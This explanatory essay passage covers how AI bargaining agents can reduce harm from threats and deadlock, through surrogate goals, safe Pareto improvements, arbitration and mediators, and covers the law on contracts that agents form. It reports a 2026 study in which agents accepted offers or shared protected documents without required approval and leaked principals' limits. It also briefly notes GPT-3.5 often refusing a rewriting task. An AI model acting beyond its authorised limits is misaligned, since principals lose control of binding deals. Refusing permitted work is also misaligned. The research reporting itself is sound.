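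Another approach reduces the damage when bargaining fails, without changing how the agents bargain. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described it in 2022 as a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every side at least as well off however the agents would have bargained. The best-known example is surrogate goals, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

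Consider the buyer's agent that threatens a damaging review, which would cost the seller $30 and the buyer $2. The seller can instruct her agent to treat a different threat, that the buyer will destroy $2 of his own money, exactly as it would treat the review. The buyer can now make that threat instead:

| | Threat of a review | Threat to destroy $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent gives in at $66 | Seller gains $6, buyer gains $34 | Seller gains $6, buyer gains $34 |
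| Seller's agent refuses and the buyer carries out the threat | Seller loses $30, buyer loses $2 | Seller loses nothing, buyer loses $2 |

If her agent refuses one threat in ten, the seller saves $3 on average and the buyer loses nothing. He also has no reason to switch to the substitute threat, so her agent might give in to it very slightly more often. The design removes the harm from threats that fail, but it doesn't stop extortion, because the buyer still gets the bicycle for $66 as often as before.

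The design depends on how the agent responds. If it ignores the loss of the buyer's $2, the buyer will go back to threatening a review. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond as the design requires in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on hostile advertisements, and a threat to burn the same amount of money. The model could only give in or refuse.

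Explaining the idea in the prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) made the responses to the two kinds of threat most similar, and a three-step procedure did almost as well. In that procedure, one copy of the model checks whether the message contains a threat to burn money, another rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and a third, which never sees the original, decides whether to give in. Keeping the steps separate matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its input shows that the threat can't hurt its user.

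The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning for reasons other than a threat, the procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% after fine-tuning. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all several generations old, and GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats. The task may be easier for newer models. But real threats allow more than two responses. For example, a seller could answer a hostile advertisement with a friendly one, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent answer to burning money would be.

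### Selling the cost of a deadlock

Deadlock over the price is harder to improve in this way. In the game between firm and flexible agents, the two sides already split the full $40 in every outcome except a collision, so giving one side more would take it from the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outsider, because their results imply that payments between the two sides can't produce a safe improvement in such a game.

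In the bicycle example, the two principals agree that if both agents turn out to be firm, the bicycle will still change hands, but the whole $40 gain will go to whoever holds a certain ticket. They sell the ticket to an outsider before the agents meet. A collision still earns each principal nothing, so neither has a new reason to be firm or flexible. Collisions happen in 36% of negotiations, so the ticket is worth $14.40 on average. Each principal gets half of that, which raises their average gain from $12.80 to $20, as much as if both agents were always flexible.

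The outsider must have no influence on the agents, and the principals must not have fixed their agents' behaviour before the sale. The ticket is worthless if its two sellers have already agreed to be flexible, so a wary outsider will pay less than $14.40, but any positive price still leaves both principals better off. The principals also need an enforceable contract, because after a collision both would rather keep the $40.

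Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of safe improvement, though not the ticket, on random two-player games of seven sizes, with 50,000 games of each size. Allowing payments between the players made improvements much more common than under earlier methods, but it also tended to give the players more to disagree about when choosing among them.

### Objections to safe improvements

One of the main objections is that a buyer and a seller who can't agree on a price may also fail to agree on which safe improvement to adopt, and each may hold out for the one that favours it.

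Making failed negotiations less harmful could also give agents less reason to keep their demands modest, much as insurance can make people careless. DiGiovanni discusses a remedy in which an agent takes part in the arrangement only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been without it. But this requires proof of what the other side would have done in a situation that never arose. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) addresses the credibility problem by building safe Pareto improvements from commitments that others can verify afterwards. This approach suits promises to pay or destroy money better than promises about how an agent would have reasoned.

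*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses programs that renegotiate. They bargain as before and compare proposals for a less harmful outcome only if bargaining fails. In DiGiovanni's example, one AI system demands 50% of a resource, and another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both still make their demands and fight, but without the device. The gain is therefore large only if the original threat was much worse than an ordinary breakdown.

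The argument for surrogate goals is also incomplete. They beat the seller's default instructions, but they might not beat other instructions she could have given, such as telling her agent to ignore all threats. Timing may matter too, since surrogate goals probably have to come before any other commitment. DiGiovanni warns that a developer could accidentally rule them out by strictly banning changes to an AI system's goals.

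### Rules that a marketplace can set

A marketplace can act on both agents at once, for instance by sending failed negotiations to an arbitrator. If the arbitrator splits the difference, an extreme demand helps the side that makes it, because each dollar the seller adds to her price raises the result by 50 cents. The economist Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966 to remove this incentive. Each side submits one price, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two unchanged. Major League Baseball has used the method for players' salaries since 1974.

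Suppose the price the arbitrator considers fair is equally likely to be anywhere between $75 and $85, and the arbitrator picks the offer closer to it. If the buyer submits $75, a seller who submits $85 wins half the time, for an average price of $80. If she submits $92, she wins only when the arbitrator's figure is above $83.50, which happens 15% of the time, and the average price falls to $77.55. Her best offer is $85, and by the same reasoning the buyer's is $75. If the range were wider, their offers would be further apart, so the method moderates demands only if both sides can roughly predict the arbitrator's figure.

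Moderate demands don't guarantee voluntary agreement. In a laboratory comparison that Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues published in 1992, disagreement was at least as common among pairs under final-offer arbitration as among pairs under ordinary arbitration. An arbitrator can also impose a sale that should not happen. If the seller's limit is $90, a forced sale at $75 costs her $15. Final-offer arbitration therefore suits disputes in which the two sides need some agreement, such as the renewal of a supply contract, better than it suits sales between strangers.

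A deadline with a default split needs no arbitrator. The marketplace could announce that the bicycle will sell for $80 at noon unless the agents agree on something else or a principal withdraws. A seller's ultimatum of $92 is pointless because the buyer can wait until noon. But if price is the only issue, neither agent will accept anything worse than the default, so the marketplace has in effect posted a price. Like any fixed price, the default will prevent some worthwhile sales when buyers' and sellers' limits vary. It is more useful in contracts with several terms, where the agents may find an exchange they both prefer. The side that the default favours has a reason to stall, so the default has to be close to what the two would have agreed.

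Madmon and Tennenholtz want a mediator to step in earlier, when principals choose their agents. In one of their invented examples, two firms each choose between a strong model and a cheap one. The second firm can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which makes the bargaining more efficient but shifts much of the surplus to that firm. In equilibrium, both firms use cheap models, the second uses the tool, and each gets 3.90. With strong models and no tool, the first would get 3.91 and the second 4.23. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the first gets 4.62 and the second 3.85, which raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47.

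The ban leaves the second firm slightly worse off, so it has a reason to oppose the ban or leave the platform. Access to market prices can also protect a weak bargainer from a bad deal. A platform that earns its fees from sellers might ban a tool that provides this access and justify the ban as efficient.

A mediator can also coordinate principals without banning anything. In the bicycle game, it could toss a coin and, depending on the result, advise one principal to send a firm agent and the other to send a flexible one. The principal advised to be flexible gets $8 by complying and nothing by ignoring the advice. The other gets $32 by complying and $20 by ignoring it. Both comply, so negotiations never deadlock, and each principal gains $20 on average instead of $12.80. Economists call this a correlated equilibrium. The scheme fails if a principal has already locked in a firm agent before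 the toss, and it is less attractive to someone who sells only one bicycle and loses the toss.

### Asking a person before the deal closes

Many commercial systems already require a person to approve the final offer. This weakens ultimatums, but a principal can abuse it by rejecting the price the agents agreed on and asking for a little more. A marketplace could limit this by giving the principal a short time to accept or refuse, with no counteroffers.

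People like to keep control. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each group played one game with an AI advisor whose proposals they could change, one with a coach that commented on their own proposals, and one with a delegate that acted without approval. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and people could always choose to act alone. Afterwards, 44% preferred the advisor and 19% the delegate.

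Only access to the delegate seemed to raise the group's total gain, which was about 62% of the possible maximum, compared with about 54% for people without AI. The advisor added less than one percentage point, which the researchers attribute to people changing or ignoring good suggestions and returning to cautious trades that looked even. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10), and the comparison group came from an earlier experiment. Each turn also lasted only 60 seconds, and the model took about ten of them, so people had little time to consider its advice. Someone approving one final price for a flat has more time and more at stake.

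Requiring the principal's approval works only if the agent asks for it. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 models with downloadable weights in simulated disputes and sales. Each agent was allowed to accept some offers alone, had to ask its principal about others, and was forbidden to go below a limit. Depending on the model, agents accepted an offer or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. When the principal raised the limit during the talks, 13% of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

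Ordinary software that blocked unapproved actions removed nearly all unauthorised agreements in the one model Liu tested it on. It did not control what the agent wrote, and the models revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. The other side was a program that, once it learned the limit, offered exactly that and refused to change its offer. When a careful rule-based agent revealed the limit in one sentence, its average share of the achievable gain fell from 70% to zero. The program exploits such slips more fully than most current language models do. Still, a person asked to approve the final offer sees only an acceptable price and can't tell that the agent's own message led to the ultimatum.

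### When an agent's offer binds its principal

Once two agents agree, the law generally treats their deal as a contract. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Article 12 of the 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts contains a similar rule, as does the UN's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adopt as their own law.

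The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an agent in the traditional legal sense. The duties of loyalty and confidentiality that Liu tests bind human agents and firms, so they don't automatically apply to software. But a principal can't easily blame the software. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about a discount.

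A seller whose agent agrees to $50 will therefore usually have to sell at $50, whatever her private instructions said. Courts make exceptions for some mistakes, chiefly when the other side knew about them. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020, a fault led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority let the trades stand because it found that the programmer on the winning side did not know of any such mistake when he wrote the program. Under certain conditions, the US act of 1999 also lets a person cancel a deal if they made a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. This rule gives companies a reason to add a confirmation step.

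Contract law does little to help a seller commit to an ultimatum. Under section 2-205 of the US Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant's signed promise to keep an offer open can bind the merchant for up to three months. If the offer is $92, the promise obliges the merchant to sell at that price if the buyer accepts, but it doesn't stop the merchant from taking $80.

### Personalised prices and refusal to bargain

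The rules on personalised prices mostly require disclosure. Directive (EU) 2019/2161, which EU countries have had to apply since 28 May 2022, requires online traders to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. It doesn't cover prices that only follow market demand. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires a notice beside many prices that an algorithm sets using a customer's personal data. A seller's agent that looks up a buyer's purchase history before it names a price would probably need to give such a notice. It is less clear whether an agent that learns about the buyer only from the offers in the conversation would need to give one.

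The US Robinson–Patman Act of 1936 can forbid a seller from charging competing businesses different prices for the same goods when this may harm competition. It allows differences that reflect costs or match a rival's offer. A supplier whose agent negotiates separately with a thousand shops could break this law even if no person chose to discriminate.

Refusing to haggle is normally legal, so the bicycle seller's agent may name $92 and end the conversation. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the US Supreme Court recognised that private traders may choose whom to deal with if they are not trying to create or maintain a monopoly.

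Wage talks are the main exception. Since 1947 the US National Labor Relations Act has required employers and unions to bargain in good faith, though it doesn't require either side to agree or make a concession. General Electric opened talks with what it considered a fair offer, advertised it to its workers and refused to change it without new information. In 1969 a federal appeals court ruled against the company, holding that an employer could stand firm but could not combine take-it-or-leave-it offers with so much publicity about its firmness that it could no longer change its position.
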